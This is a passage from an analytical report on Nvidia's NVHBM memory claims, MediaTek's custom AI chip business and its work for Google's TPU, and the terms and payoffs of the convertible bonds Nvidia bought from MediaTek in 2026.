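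Either way, the figure refers to extra room for arithmetic units, on-chip memory or other features, not a 25% increase in computing speed. It depends on how much of the die the memory interface originally took up. If NVHBM removes 67% of the interface and this adds 25% to the rest of the die, the interface must have covered about 27% of the original die. A design with fewer memory stacks would gain less.

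The power saving is also smaller than it looks. Nvidia says the saving would make room for up to 15,000 more 2,000-watt XPUs in a one-gigawatt data center. Such a data center would hold 500,000 XPUs if they used all its power, so the gain is 3%, or about 60 watts per XPU. Nvidia also doesn't say whether the 15% includes the controller's power, which has moved from the XPU's power budget to the memory's.

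The bandwidth implied by a 30% gain depends on whose HBM4E Nvidia used as the baseline. Samsung's samples run at 14 gigabits per second per pin, according to Yicai's *HBM4E竞速开启，SK海力士与三星电子抢跑* (2026), which works out to 3.6 terabytes per second per stack. A 30% gain would raise that to 4.7 terabytes per second, only 14% more than SK Hynix's standard HBM4E. The same gain over SK Hynix's speed would give 5.3 terabytes per second. A faster link can't deliver more data than the DRAM layers supply, and Nvidia has not explained how those layers will keep up.

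According to Counterpoint Research, outsiders can check only the claim that the interface takes up less area, because this follows from the smaller number of pins. Nvidia's other claims are design claims that compare a product not yet shipping with one that had not reached volume production when Nvidia made them.

### When HBM4E and NVHBM will be available

Nvidia's newest machines use HBM4, although *Nvidia unveils alternative high bandwidth technology to bolster AI cards* (Patrizio, 2026) calls HBM4E the current standard. SK Hynix began mass-production shipments of HBM4 to Nvidia at the end of June 2026, according to *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp* (Wang, 2026).

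Samsung sent customers the first HBM4E samples in late May, and SK Hynix followed in June. An industry official quoted in ANI's *SK hynix Ships HBM4E Samples to Fuel AI Race* (2026) said neither company had announced that its samples had passed customers' tests. Samsung's yield, the share of usable parts, was above 70% in internal tests by July, according to Chen's *Samsung's HBM4E yield tops 70%* (2026). In September, TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use* described HBM4E as still at the sampling stage, with volume shipments expected in 2027.

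NVHBM is further off. Nvidia has not given a shipping date or said which of its own GPUs will use it first. Amazon, the only named partner, has not committed to using it in a particular chip. In an earlier report, TrendForce expected Nvidia to use standard HBM4E in the first half of 2027 and customized versions from the second half through 2028. That would fit with the rest of MediaTek's platform, which is likely to arrive in 2028. By then, XPU designers may be able to choose among several kinds of custom memory, and the comparison with standard HBM4E would matter less.

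### What 30% more bandwidth buys

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. This sets a limit:

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Suppose an XPU has eight HBM4E stacks with a total bandwidth of 32 terabytes per second and runs a model with 100 billion one-byte parameters. The model uses every parameter for each token, so the XPU must read 100 gigabytes per token. For a single user, it can generate at most 32,000 ÷ 100 = 320 tokens per second. With 30% more bandwidth, the limit rises to 416.

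In practice, an XPU serves many users at once. It reads the parameters once and uses them to calculate a token for every user, so it reads fewer bytes per token. But it still does the arithmetic for each token separately, which takes about two operations per parameter, or 200 billion per token. If the XPU can do 10 quadrillion operations per second, that takes 0.02 milliseconds per user. The table shows how long the XPU takes to produce one token for every user, assuming that it reads and calculates at the same time, so the total time is that of the slower task.

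| Users at once | Reading, HBM4E | Reading, 30% more bandwidth | Calculating | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.13 ms | 2.40 ms | 0.02 ms | 30% |
| 140 | 3.13 ms | 2.40 ms | 2.80 ms | 12% |
| 200 | 3.13 ms | 2.40 ms | 4.00 ms | None |

With 200 users, the arithmetic units are already constantly busy, so faster memory only delivers data before they can use it. The same usually happens when a model reads a long prompt, because the chip can process many of the prompt's tokens together.

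Memory speed can become the limit again in long conversations. The model keeps a record of each conversation, called the KV cache, and has to reread it for every new token. Users can't share this record as they share the parameters. In the example, the XPU can read 0.64 gigabytes in the time it takes to calculate one user's token. If each user's cache is one gigabyte, reading takes longer than calculating no matter how many users there are, and the XPU gets the full 30% gain from faster memory. Memory speed is also likely to limit AI agents that work through long documents or large amounts of code.

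When computation limits performance, the extra area on the compute die could help. With 25% more arithmetic units, the XPU in the example would serve its 200 users in 3.2 milliseconds instead of 4. Those units would also need more power, and the roughly 60 watts saved on memory would probably supply only a small part of that in a 2,000-watt chip. Nvidia's claim of 30% more overall performance is therefore plausible for work that depends mainly on memory, but not every XPU will gain that much.

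### Is NVHBM a new kind of memory?

In *NVHBM is not a memory revolution*, an analysis for the Taiwanese technology publication DIGITIMES, Weng (2026) argues that NVHBM extends existing custom HBM, in which the base die is designed for a particular customer, and calls it a "managed" form of custom HBM. Nvidia moves the controller into the base die and supplies its own interfaces, but the memory technology isn't new.

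Marvell announced the same basic idea in December 2024, with Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix as partners. Shilov noted at the time, in *Marvell develops custom HBM memory solutions*, that working with all three could make it widely available. Marvell claimed up to 25% more computing area, as Nvidia now does, and a 70% cut in memory interface power. It also claimed 33% more memory capacity, which Nvidia does not. By August 2025, *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) was covering custom base dies for OpenAI, Nvidia and AMD, and ways to move the memory controller off the accelerator.

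Amazon's chip designers call NVHBM "a new architectural approach", and Counterpoint Research agrees that it is a real architectural step. But Counterpoint's analyst Neil Shah also wrote, "The technology is not new. The distribution is." This seems right. Custom HBM has usually meant a separate engineering project for each customer. The newsletter writer Damnang describes three ways to run one: the memory maker designs the base die to the customer's specification, a design partner such as Marvell develops it with the memory makers, or the customer designs the logic itself, as Nvidia does. NVHBM lets other companies use the result of Nvidia's project, so a company building its first XPU could get custom memory without hiring a team to design it.

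### What it means for the memory makers

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would still make the DRAM and sell the stacks, but Nvidia would design the controller, the interface and the link between the dies. Counterpoint Research says the memory makers would build that layer to order. Nvidia says several memory makers will offer NVHBM but has not named them.

A single design makes the suppliers easier to swap, because a buyer can compare them on price, yield and delivery if all three build stacks that work with the same XPU. TrendForce reported an industry view that Nvidia wanted its own base die so it could take back control from memory makers such as SK Hynix, since the company that sets the specification has more say over who supplies the part.

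SK Hynix probably has the most to lose from this. It had 58% of HBM revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to ANI, and much of its strength came from base dies that it designed itself. It also agreed in July to develop the next generation of HBM with Nvidia (Chen, 2026, *SK Hynix and Nvidia strike long-term deal to co-develop next-generation HBM*). A ready-made base die could help Samsung and Micron win orders without matching SK Hynix's design. It would also compete with their own plans, since Yicai reports that Samsung expects to ship samples of its own custom HBM from 2027.

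The memory shortage limits how hard Nvidia can bargain with memory suppliers, because suppliers that can sell everything they make have little reason to accept poor terms. Kwon (2026) reported in August, in *엔비디아 컨콜서 삼성·SK·LG·현대차 언급…韓 기업 존재감 커져*, that Nvidia's purchase commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, mainly because of memory. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said memory prices had risen more than the company expected and could rise further in 2027.

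Custom memory also carries a risk for memory makers because, as Damnang points out, they can't sell a stack containing one customer's circuits to anyone else. NVHBM might reduce that risk if several XPU customers use identical stacks, but the makers would still depend on demand for Nvidia's design.

### What Nvidia gains

With NVHBM, Nvidia can contribute to an XPU's memory as well as its network and rack. Counterpoint Research sees the commercial aim as a larger share of spending on chips that Nvidia doesn't design. Nvidia has not said how it will charge for NVHBM or whether it will earn a fee on each stack a memory maker sells. It says it will also use the technology in future GPUs, which would let it spread the development cost over more products and give memory makers a larger order to prepare for.

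Weng also thinks Nvidia is trying to define how custom AI chips connect to memory and to one another. An XPU designed only for NVHBM has no standard controller or PHY, so if Nvidia raises its price or falls behind schedule, the XPU's owner would have to redesign the compute die to use ordinary HBM. The owner could turn to another memory supplier if one ran short, but all of them would be building Nvidia's design.

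That dependence may also deter some buyers. TrendForce cited a *Commercial Times* report that Nvidia's base die might have a limited effect on the custom chip business, because cloud companies had invested in their own chips partly to rely less on Nvidia.

### What MediaTek's customers can choose

Nvidia and MediaTek say customers can tailor memory to their needs. Since Nvidia describes NVHBM as a standard implementation, this probably means choosing the type and number of stacks, not changing the controller inside them.

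MediaTek's customers don't have to use NVHBM or the rest of Nvidia's platform. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia invests $3.5B in MediaTek as part of expanded AI chip partnership* (2026) describes NVLink Fusion as one of the connections MediaTek offers. A customer that picks a different one can still use standard HBM or develop custom memory with a memory maker.

A MediaTek custom chip without NVLink probably can't use NVHBM. Nvidia offers the memory to NVLink Fusion customers, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth, 15% lower power* describes it as available only to Nvidia's custom chip partners. The restriction looks commercial, since the memory and network links are separate parts of the package and neither obviously needs the other. Nvidia has not said whether a company that joins the program could use the memory without the NVLink chiplet and switches. A MediaTek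 customer that wants to do so would need Nvidia's agreement before designing the compute die, because keeping standard HBM as a fallback would mean including a second controller and PHY and giving up much of the area that NVHBM is supposed to free.

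## How MediaTek builds chips for other companies

A custom accelerator goes through much the same stages whether or not its owner uses Nvidia's platform, but MediaTek's share of the work varies. When MediaTek (2026) reported its results in February, chief executive Rick Tsai called the arrangement a "hybrid" business model and said the company's contribution would change with each chip generation.

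### From the design to the rack

The customer's engineers first work out which calculations in its programs take the most time. They then choose how many arithmetic units and how much on-chip memory to include, and write the logic in code that design software converts into circuits. They also have to guess what AI models will look like when the chip arrives. Tsai told analysts that a chip this complex takes years to go from design to production, and that AI changes in the meantime.

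The chip needs input and output (I/O) circuits to exchange data with memory and other chips. MediaTek sells these as subsystems that it has already tested, and it develops its own SerDes and die-to-die links. Its next SerDes, called 448G, should send about 448 gigabits per second over each lane. The company is weaker in co-packaged optics, which put the optical parts inside the chip's package. In April, when MediaTek (2026) disclosed a $90 million investment in the optics company Ayar Labs, Tsai called MediaTek "a latecomer" and said customers would probably need the technology around 2028 or 2029. Nvidia's platform includes photonic links, which MediaTek could sell if its own optics are late.

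In the physical design stage, engineers place the circuits and wires on the die so that signals arrive on time and no part gets too hot. MediaTek does this with TSMC, and the two companies adjust the design and the manufacturing process to suit each other. MediaTek then sends the finished layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. Mistakes are much more expensive to fix after that, because TSMC may have to make new masks (the templates it uses to print the circuits) and the customer has to wait for another batch of wafers.

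Packaging joins the compute dies, I/O dies and memory stacks. MediaTek told investors in July that it works with two methods. TSMC's CoWoS puts the dies on a large silicon interposer. Intel's EMIB-T embeds small silicon bridges in the package substrate, only where neighboring dies need to exchange data. This takes less silicon, which helps with very large packages, but a Goldman Sachs analyst said in April that it was not yet the mainstream choice. DIGITIMES's *英特爾EMIB良率達標 聯發科第2代ASIC產品2028準時量產* (2026) reported that MediaTek's second accelerator uses Intel's method and that MediaTek was very satisfied with the yield.

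Investors keep asking about packaging yield because one bad joint can waste every good die in the package. Suppose a package holds 12 pieces of silicon and each attachment succeeds 99% of the time. All 12 succeed in about 89% of packages (0.99¹²), so each working package costs 13% more than its parts and assembly. At a 98% success rate per attachment, 78% of packages work and the extra cost rises to 27%.

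Factories test the dies before packaging, to avoid putting a faulty one beside expensive memory, and test the finished package again. Engineers then run the customer's software on the first chips, a stage called bring-up, to look for faults that their simulations missed. They also heat and cool the package repeatedly, because a joint that works at first can fail months later.

The last stage is the rack. In April, MediaTek's chief financial officer, David Ku, said the company was discussing rack work with customers but had included none in its forecasts for 2026 and 2027. A Morgan Stanley analyst had worried that MediaTek would lose business if it could supply only chips, citing Anthropic as an example of a buyer that wants support for complete racks. Four months after Ku's comments, the Nvidia agreement gave MediaTek a finished rack design to offer.

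### What Nvidia's platform replaces

*MediaTek expands from smartphones into AI infrastructure* (Peddie and Maher, 2026) describes two options for customers that MediaTek presented at an event in New York. A customer can design an XPU and connect it through NVLink Fusion, or MediaTek can take responsibility for the whole accelerator, including its computing units, memory interfaces and I/O, through tape-out and bring-up. The table shows how Nvidia's platform changes each stage.

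| Stage | Who does it without the platform | With the NVLink Fusion platform |
|---|---|---|
| Compute design | The customer, sometimes with MediaTek | No change |
| Scale-up connection | MediaTek or the customer | Nvidia's chiplet replaces most of it; the compute die still needs an interface |
| Memory interface | MediaTek or the customer | NVHBM replaces most of it |
| Physical layout | MediaTek | No change for the compute die |
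| Wafer manufacture | TSMC | No change for the compute die; Nvidia supplies the chiplet |
| Packaging | TSMC or Intel, with MediaTek | Starts from a tested design, but someone still has to assemble each package |
| Testing and bring-up | MediaTek and the customer | Fewer unknown parts, but the compute die and the full package still need testing |
| Rack | The customer and its suppliers | Nvidia's design replaces most of the engineering |

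Nvidia describes the platform as "prequalified", which can apply only to the parts that already exist. Nobody can qualify a customer's compute die before it is designed, and it may draw more power or produce more heat than the tested package allows. The customer also still has to wait for wafers.

### How long a project takes and what it costs

MediaTek has not published a schedule or budget for a typical project, but its statements about the second accelerator give a minimum length. In October 2025, Tsai told analysts about another project that would bring in revenue from 2028, according to Reuters' *Taiwan's MediaTek targets billions in AI accelerator chip revenue by 2027* (2025). If this is the chip that MediaTek now expects to produce in high volume in the first quarter of 2028, the project will have taken at least 26 months, not counting any work done before Tsai mentioned it.

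The date for mass production may have slipped slightly. In April 2026 MediaTek aimed to start by the end of 2027. In July it projected high-volume production in 2028, and in October it specified the first quarter of that year. These statements could all be true if MediaTek makes a small number of chips first, but the later two would also fit a delay of a few months. Liu (2026) reported in *MediaTek pins second ASIC project and customer to 2028* that, on the October earnings call, Tsai and Ku had to respond to rumors of a delay and described the project as on track.

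Costs are harder to estimate because MediaTek's research and development spending, NT$42.2 billion (about $1.3 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, covers all its products, including those for phones and cars. Production also ties up cash, since a design partner may have to pay for wafers, substrates and packaging months before its customer pays for the chips. A company with one very large customer therefore needs a lot of money up front. MediaTek's inventories rose by about NT$55 billion ($1.7 billion) in the same quarter, and its operations used more cash than they brought in. Blackwood notes that management did not explain the inventory increase, but thinks MediaTek was probably preparing to ship accelerators in the fourth quarter.

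### Who sells the chiplet

Nvidia and MediaTek have not disclosed the price of the NVLink Fusion chiplet, whether customers will also owe royalties, or which company will sell it to them. Patrick Moorhead of the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy expects Nvidia to earn some revenue from every XPU that uses its network, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia to invest $3.5B in MediaTek for AI edge-to-cloud computing*. ServeTheHome writes that MediaTek can now offer the technology directly to its customers, which could mean that MediaTek buys chiplets and resells them inside the finished package. Nvidia could also sell them to the customer, which would give them to MediaTek for assembly.

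The choice would affect MediaTek's reported gross margin. Suppose, for illustration, that it sells an accelerator for $10,000 and makes a gross profit of $4,000, a margin of 40%. If it also buys a $2,000 chiplet and passes it on at cost, the price rises to $12,000 and the margin falls to 33%, although the gross profit is the same. Ku has told investors that the gross margin on custom chips depends on each project's business model, and that the projects should raise the company's operating margin, which also accounts for research and overheads.

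MediaTek may earn less on an XPU that contains Nvidia's chiplet than on one that uses MediaTek's own I/O, because Nvidia would supply one of the more valuable parts of the chip. MediaTek would still be paid for the layout, packaging and supply management.

### Revenue from custom chips

MediaTek has raised its forecasts several times in a year. Where it gave a market size and a share instead of a revenue figure, the last column shows the two multiplied together.

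| When | Revenue in 2026 | MediaTek's market estimate and target share | Implied annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1 billion | $50 billion by 2028; 10–15% | $5 billion to $7.5 billion |
| February 2026 | More than $1 billion | $50 billion to $70 billion in 2028; 10–15% | $5 billion to $10.5 billion |
| April 2026 | About $2 billion | $70 billion to $80 billion in 2027; 10–15% | $7 billion to $12 billion |
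| July 2026 | More than $2 billion | $80 billion in 2027; 15–20% | $12 billion to $16 billion |
| October 2026 | $2.5 billion in the fourth quarter | About 20% in 2027 | About $16 billion, MediaTek's own figure |

Much of the increase comes from a larger market estimate, which Tsai described in April as "first order in nature", meaning rough. The fourth-quarter figure is firmer because MediaTek gave it after the first shipments had begun, with only two months of the quarter left. The 2027 forecast also depends on supply, and MediaTek said in October that it was still working with its suppliers to get more capacity.

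MediaTek's phone chips brought in a record of just over $10 billion in 2025, and about $1.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If MediaTek meets its forecast, its first accelerator will bring in more in the fourth quarter than its phone chips did in the third. In 2027, the accelerator would bring in more than phone chips did in 2025, and about 84% as much as the whole company's 2025 revenue.

The rest of the business looks weaker over the same period. Blackwood calculates that the fourth-quarter guidance leaves about NT$137 billion for everything except the accelerator, compared with total revenue of NT$168 billion in the third quarter. The actual fall is smaller than the 18% these figures imply, because the third-quarter total included some accelerators. Outsiders can't yet tell how many, because MediaTek reports them within Smart Edge Platforms, which also includes PCs, cars and televisions.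 Ku said in April that the company would probably consider reporting them separately from 2027.

The guidance also allows a rough estimate of how profitable the accelerator is. MediaTek expects a total gross margin of 45% in the fourth quarter, give or take 1.5 percentage points, on revenue of about NT$216 billion. If its other products keep the third quarter's 46.3%, then:

accelerator margin ≈ (0.45 × 216 − 0.463 × 137) ÷ 79 ≈ 43%

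The result ranges from about 39% to 47% across MediaTek's guidance. This is higher than one might expect for a design partner with a single powerful customer, but the estimate would be wrong if the margin on phones or televisions changed much in the quarter. MediaTek also expects operating expenses to fall from 30% of revenue to about 26%, because revenue is growing faster than engineering costs. That would raise its operating margin from 16% to about 19%.

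Analysts expect much higher custom chip revenue. *MediaTek's AI ASICs growth to offset smartphone weakness* (Ansari, 2026) gives average forecasts of NT$535 billion (about $17 billion) for 2027 and NT$1.4 trillion (about $44 billion) for 2028. The 2028 forecast is more than twice MediaTek's total revenue in 2025. It depends on the second accelerator arriving on time and in large numbers, in a package that few companies have used for this purpose. MediaTek expects its custom chip revenue to grow in 2028 but has not given a figure.

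### The Google TPU

MediaTek says it built its first accelerator for a major US cloud provider, which it does not name. Ryan Shrout, an analyst quoted by GamesBeat, says MediaTek is a design partner for Google's tensor processing unit (TPU), an XPU that Google has developed over several generations.

MediaTek's April earnings call supports this. Sunny Lin of UBS said the customer had announced the product a week earlier. Tsai replied that there were two chips, that both could "do the job", and that it was secondary whether MediaTek's was "a T or I", meaning for training models or for inference (running them). Google introduced its eighth-generation TPU that month in a training version and an inference version, so MediaTek's first accelerator is probably one of those two chips. Liu reports that MediaTek's second accelerator is for the same customer. Tsai called it "the next generation", which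 would make it a ninth-generation TPU if Google keeps the same numbering.

Sources disagree about which of the two eighth-generation chips is MediaTek's. Lin thought it was the one for training and found this surprising. An investment adviser quoted in SETN's *看好聯發科!第四季拉貨跳升 摩爾投顧蔡慶龍曝「關鍵數字」* (2026) said it was the one for inference, and that MediaTek would supply half of the customer's chips in 2027. The adviser's figure is hard to check, and MediaTek has confirmed neither account.

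Remarks by two analysts suggest that Google designs the compute die, while MediaTek supplies the I/O die and manages manufacturing and packaging. On the February call, Laura Chen of Citi described MediaTek's work as mainly SerDes plus a "turnkey service", meaning managing production from the finished design to the delivered chip. In April, Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs asked whether MediaTek could do "more than I/O die" on the next project. Tsai would not discuss the customer's architecture but did not correct either analyst. The project doesn't fit neatly into either of the routes that Peddie and Maher describe, because the customer keeps the most important design work and MediaTek provides the connections.

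Tsai said that MediaTek is adding more value to the second chip in both silicon and packaging, and that the chip is larger, more powerful and will probably sell for more. This could mean that MediaTek has taken on part of the compute die's layout, or only that the I/O has become more complicated. TelecomLead's *MediaTek Q3 2026 Revenue Rises 18.3% to NT$168 Billion* (2026) reports that the chip should deliver several times as much performance per watt.

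Google has other suppliers for its TPUs, including Broadcom, its long-standing design partner, and Marvell. It could also do more of the work itself by handling the layout and buying wafers directly from TSMC, an arrangement the industry calls customer-owned tooling. Analysts raised this on both calls. Tsai answered that companies usually need partners while a market is growing and changing this quickly, and that the relationship was "not a zero-sum game". That argument is reasonable for the next few years, but it gets weaker if growth slows or if Google's engineers learn to do what MediaTek now does for them.

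### Working for Google and promoting NVLink

Google connects its TPUs with its own inter-chip interconnect (ICI). In its large systems, each TPU has direct links to several neighbors in a grid that wraps around at the edges, whereas NVLink sends data through central switches. Google has built its data centers and software around the grid design for years. To use NVLink, it would have to add Nvidia's chiplet, buy Nvidia's switches and rewrite much of its networking software, and it would depend on its biggest rival in AI chips. Google is therefore a very unlikely customer for NVLink Fusion, and MediaTek has to offer Nvidia's network to other companies while it builds chips for Google's network.

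Design partners often work for companies that compete with one another, and MediaTek can reuse much of what it has developed for one customer, such as SerDes, die-to-die links and packaging, in another's chip. Tsai said in February that the company was investing in technology "not just for one customer". MediaTek was already designing PC chips with Nvidia while it worked on its first accelerator.

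Google doesn't seem to have objected. Its parent company, Alphabet, bought bonds in the same offering as Nvidia. Two months later MediaTek put its 2027 forecast for the first accelerator at the top of its earlier range, which would be odd if Google were planning to cut its orders. Google could still move later generations to another supplier, but that wouldn't affect MediaTek's revenue until 2028 at the earliest.

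The companies are more likely to come into conflict over capacity. A TPU and an XPU with NVLink would compete for the same TSMC wafers, packaging lines, memory and engineers. In April a Bank of America analyst asked how MediaTek would divide its wafers between custom chips and its own products if it received only 80% of what it needed, and Ku declined to say. The same problem would arise between two custom chip customers. MediaTek has an obvious reason to put the existing customer first, because the first accelerator is expected to bring in about $16 billion in 2027 and there is no published forecast for NVLink Fusion.

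Confidentiality is another concern, because MediaTek's engineers know a good deal about Google's plans that Nvidia would find useful. Companies normally protect such information with contracts and separate teams. Nvidia and MediaTek did not describe any such safeguards in their August announcement, but a lender doesn't automatically get access to a borrower's customer projects.

MediaTek's own interests may also conflict with NVLink Fusion. If analysts are right that MediaTek supplies the TPU's I/O die, then Nvidia's chiplet replaces the part that won MediaTek its largest customer. MediaTek would probably rather sell its own SerDes to customers willing to use them, and offer NVLink to those that have already chosen Nvidia's racks or have no network of their own. Its support for UALink suggests the same preference. The agreement with Nvidia lets MediaTek compete for customers it might otherwise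 have lost, without giving up its own technology.

### What Tsai has said since, and who has signed up

Tsai was cautious when asked in February, before the deal, whether NVLink Fusion had brought in any custom chip business. Tsai said the model was still "being developed" and was complex both technically and commercially, and that the two companies were working on potential customers together.

Since August, Tsai has talked more about demand and supply than about NVLink. SETN's *黃仁勳、蔡力行同台受訪秀兄弟情！相識25年 砸1107億合作「十年藍圖」* (2026) reports that, in a joint Bloomberg interview with Jensen Huang, Tsai called AI demand diverse and said MediaTek would keep investing in custom chips, interconnect designs and advanced packaging. MediaTek is therefore still developing its own interconnects alongside Nvidia's. On October 30, Tsai said that AI demand would keep growing "for sure", though the rate might vary,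 and called TSMC "our most important partner", according to Reuters' *Chip designer MediaTek says AI demand growth will continue 'for sure'* (2026). He also said that the bond offering had improved MediaTek's ability to secure critical components. Better access to components helps the Google project at least as much as NVLink Fusion.

By early December 2026, neither Nvidia nor MediaTek had named a customer that would use NVLink Fusion through MediaTek. Amazon, the best-known customer for the technology, has agreed to use Nvidia's interconnect with chips it develops internally, according to a Bloomberg report cited in TrendForce's *NVIDIA's First Investment in a Taiwan-Listed Firm in Spotlight* (2026). That agreement is separate from MediaTek's.

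MediaTek has a second custom chip customer and expects the first revenue from it in 2028. TelecomLead reports that MediaTek has not disclosed the customer's name, the value of the contract or the number of chips. SETN's *聯發科Q4怎麼看？* (2026) describes the customer as non-Chinese, which rules out few of the likely buyers. The 2028 date would fit a chip built on the new platform, since Nvidia's Rosa CPU should arrive at about the same time. But MediaTek said in April, four months before it adopted the full platform, that some of its talks with new customers were already in their final stages. If the second customer came out of those talks, it may well have chosen its network before Nvidia's new parts were available.

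## The terms of the convertible bonds

The bonds that MediaTek priced on August 31, 2026 pay no regular interest. The buyers, chiefly Nvidia, accepted this because they can take MediaTek shares instead of repayment if the share price rises far enough.

### How a convertible bond pays

An ordinary bond pays interest until a set date, called maturity, when the lender gets the money back. A convertible bond also lets the lender exchange it for shares. The number of shares is the bond's face value (the amount lent) divided by the conversion price, so a $1,000 bond with a conversion price of $100 can be exchanged for 10 shares.

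At maturity the lender takes whichever is worth more. If the shares trade at $150, the 10 shares are worth $1,500 and the lender converts. If they trade at $60, the lender takes the $1,000. In general:

value at maturity = the larger of the repayment and (number of shares × share price)

Lenders accept less interest in exchange for the option to convert their bonds into shares. They accept even less when the share price moves a lot, because they profit from a large rise but still get repaid after a large fall, as long as the company can pay.

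Investors sometimes value the option to convert a bond into shares more than all the interest they would otherwise earn. The Taiwanese chipmaker UMC sold $1.8 billion of convertible bonds in October 2026, half due in 2028 and half in 2031. According to the company's statement in 中央社's *聯華電子宣布18億美元海外可轉換公司債完成訂價* (2026), buyers of the 2031 bonds who don't convert will get back only 98.76% of their money, a return of minus 0.25% a year. Investors still asked for about five times as many bonds as UMC was selling. UMC's shares had risen 210% since the start of the year, and the buyers presumably hoped they would keep rising.

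A bond with a 0% coupon pays no regular interest but can still pay a return when it matures. The computer maker Gigabyte sold $500 million of five-year convertible bonds with a 0% coupon in May 2026, but it will add 2.25% a year when it repays them, according to Washinmura's *GIGABYTE Completes Pricing for 5th Overseas Unsecured Convertible Bond* (2026). WT Microelectronics, a chip distributor, sold two-year bonds with a 0% coupon and a yield of 1.125% a year.

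MediaTek's bonds have a 0% coupon too. News reports of the terms don't give the amount due at maturity, so the calculations below assume that MediaTek repays exactly what it borrowed.

### The published terms

| Term | MediaTek's bonds |
|---|---|
| Total | $3.9 billion |
| Nvidia's purchase | 17,500 units, worth $3.5 billion |
| Coupon | 0% |
| Collateral | None |
| Issue date and Singapore listing | September 8, 2026 |
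| Maturity | September 8, 2031 |
| Initial conversion price | NT$4,513.75 per share |
| Conversion period | From three months after issue until maturity |
| Maximum dilution | 1.67% |

Most of these terms come from TrendForce, which relays the *Commercial Times*. Newtalk's *輝達砸千億認購海外可轉債！聯發科開盤股價一字鎖漲停* (2026), citing MediaTek's stock exchange filing, reports that the company set the conversion price at 115% of its August 31 closing share price of NT$3,925. The maturity date and conversion period come from 황's *엔비디아-미디어텍 35억달러 동맹 ② '신의 한 수' 두 배 랠리 예고* (2026). Holders could not convert until three months after the issue date, which is about December 8, 2026.

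MediaTek says its offering of more than NT$120 billion is the largest overseas convertible bond in the history of Taiwan's capital market, according to a DIGITIMES report by Liu (2026) from the day of the pricing. UMC's sale five weeks later was less than half as large. The server maker MiTAC raised $330 million in another offering that spring, according to Washinmura's *Announcement on the Pricing of the Company's First Overseas Unsecured Convertible Bonds* (2026).

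The conversion price is called "initial" because companies usually promise to adjust it after events such as a share split. Without that promise, MediaTek could split each share in two, and Nvidia's bonds would convert into the same number of shares, each worth half as much.

The reports don't mention early redemption, which could affect Nvidia's return. Issuers often keep the right to repay a convertible bond early once their shares have traded well above the conversion price for several weeks. When an issuer moves to do this, holders convert because the shares are worth more than the repayment. If MediaTek has this right, Nvidia may not be able to wait until 2031 to decide whether to convert. Some convertible bonds also let holders demand their money back before maturity, which would help Nvidia if MediaTek's prospects got worse.

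MediaTek's bonds probably also carry resale limits similar to those on UMC's. UMC did not register its bonds under American securities law, so nobody may offer or sell them in the United States or to Americans without an exemption. The Singapore listing gives holders of MediaTek's bonds a place to trade, but there may be little trading because one company owns nine-tenths of the issue.

### From dollars to shares

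The bonds are in US dollars and the conversion price is in New Taiwan dollars, so the number of shares depends on an exchange rate. Issuers normally fix that rate when they price the bonds, to stop currency movements from changing the number of shares. MediaTek's fixed rate is not in the news reports, but the market rate was about NT$31.6 to the dollar. At that rate:

Nvidia's shares ≈ $3.5 billion × 31.6 ÷ 4,513.75 ≈ 24.5 million

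Each unit has a face value of $200,000 and converts into about 1,400 shares. The whole issue converts into about 27.3 million.

MediaTek had 1,605 million shares outstanding, according to the Taiwanese brokerage KGI in *雙贏合作* (2026). If every holder converted, the total would rise to 1,632.3 million and Nvidia would own 1.5% of the company. The new shares would make up 1.67% of that total, which matches the published maximum dilution, so the fixed exchange rate is probably close to NT$31.6 to the US dollar.

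Dilution of 1.67% means that someone who owned 1% of MediaTek before the conversion would own about 0.98% afterwards. This reduction is small compared with ordinary movements in the share price, and it happens only if bondholders choose shares over repayment.

### Nvidia's gain or loss

The table shows what Nvidia would have at maturity for each of three share prices. The last column shows the result if it had instead bought $3.5 billion of MediaTek shares at the August 31 closing price. All figures use NT$31.6 to the dollar and leave out interest and dividends.

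| Share price in September 2031 | Value of the shares Nvidia could take | Nvidia's choice | Gain on the bonds | Gain or loss on shares bought outright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NT$2,500 | $1.94 billion | Repayment | None | Loss of $1.27 billion |
| NT$4,200 | $3.26 billion | Repayment | None | Gain of $0.25 billion |
| NT$6,600 | $5.12 billion | Shares | $1.62 billion | Gain of $2.39 billion |

The highest price is KGI's target for the twelve months after the deal. Shares bought outright would return more than the bonds at any price above NT$3,925, because $3.5 billion would have bought 28.2 million shares, 3.7 million more than Nvidia gets by converting. Nvidia gave up that extra profit for protection against a fall in the share price. This protection is useful because MediaTek's shares had traded between NT$1,145 and NT$4,640 in the previous 52 weeks.

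Nvidia also gives up dividends. KGI expects MediaTek to pay NT$67.50 per share for 2026, or about $60 million on 28.2 million shares.

The bonds have no collateral, so repayment depends on MediaTek's finances. If the company failed, Nvidia would have no claim on particular assets, though as a lender it would rank ahead of shareholders. Failure looks unlikely, since MediaTek's cash exceeded its debts by NT$224 billion (about $7.1 billion) at the end of 2025, according to KGI.

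Currency movements could also change the result. UMC and WT Microelectronics both linked their bonds to the New Taiwan dollar, which normally means that the issuer owes a fixed sum in that currency and pays it in US dollars at the exchange rate at the time. If MediaTek's bonds work this way and the rate goes to NT$35 to the US dollar, Nvidia would get back only $3.16 billion. If they don't, Nvidia would get its full $3.5 billion, but at that rate MediaTek's cost of repaying the whole issue would rise from NT$123 billion to NT$137 billion.

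### The interest Nvidia gives up

Suppose that Nvidia could have earned 4% a year on a safe dollar investment. That is $140 million in the first year, and with compounding:

forgone interest = $3.5 billion × (1.04⁵ − 1) ≈ $0.76 billion

At the 2.25% that Gigabyte pays on its convertible bonds, the figure would be about $0.41 billion.

Nvidia can easily afford either sum. It reported net income of $59.7 billion for the last quarter before the deal, so $0.76 billion is a little more than one day's profit. But to match the 4% return from the safe investment, Nvidia would need MediaTek's shares to reach about NT$5,490 by September 2031, 40% above the August 31 close. At a price between NT$4,513.75 and NT$5,490, Nvidia would profit from converting but earn less than it would have from the safe investment.

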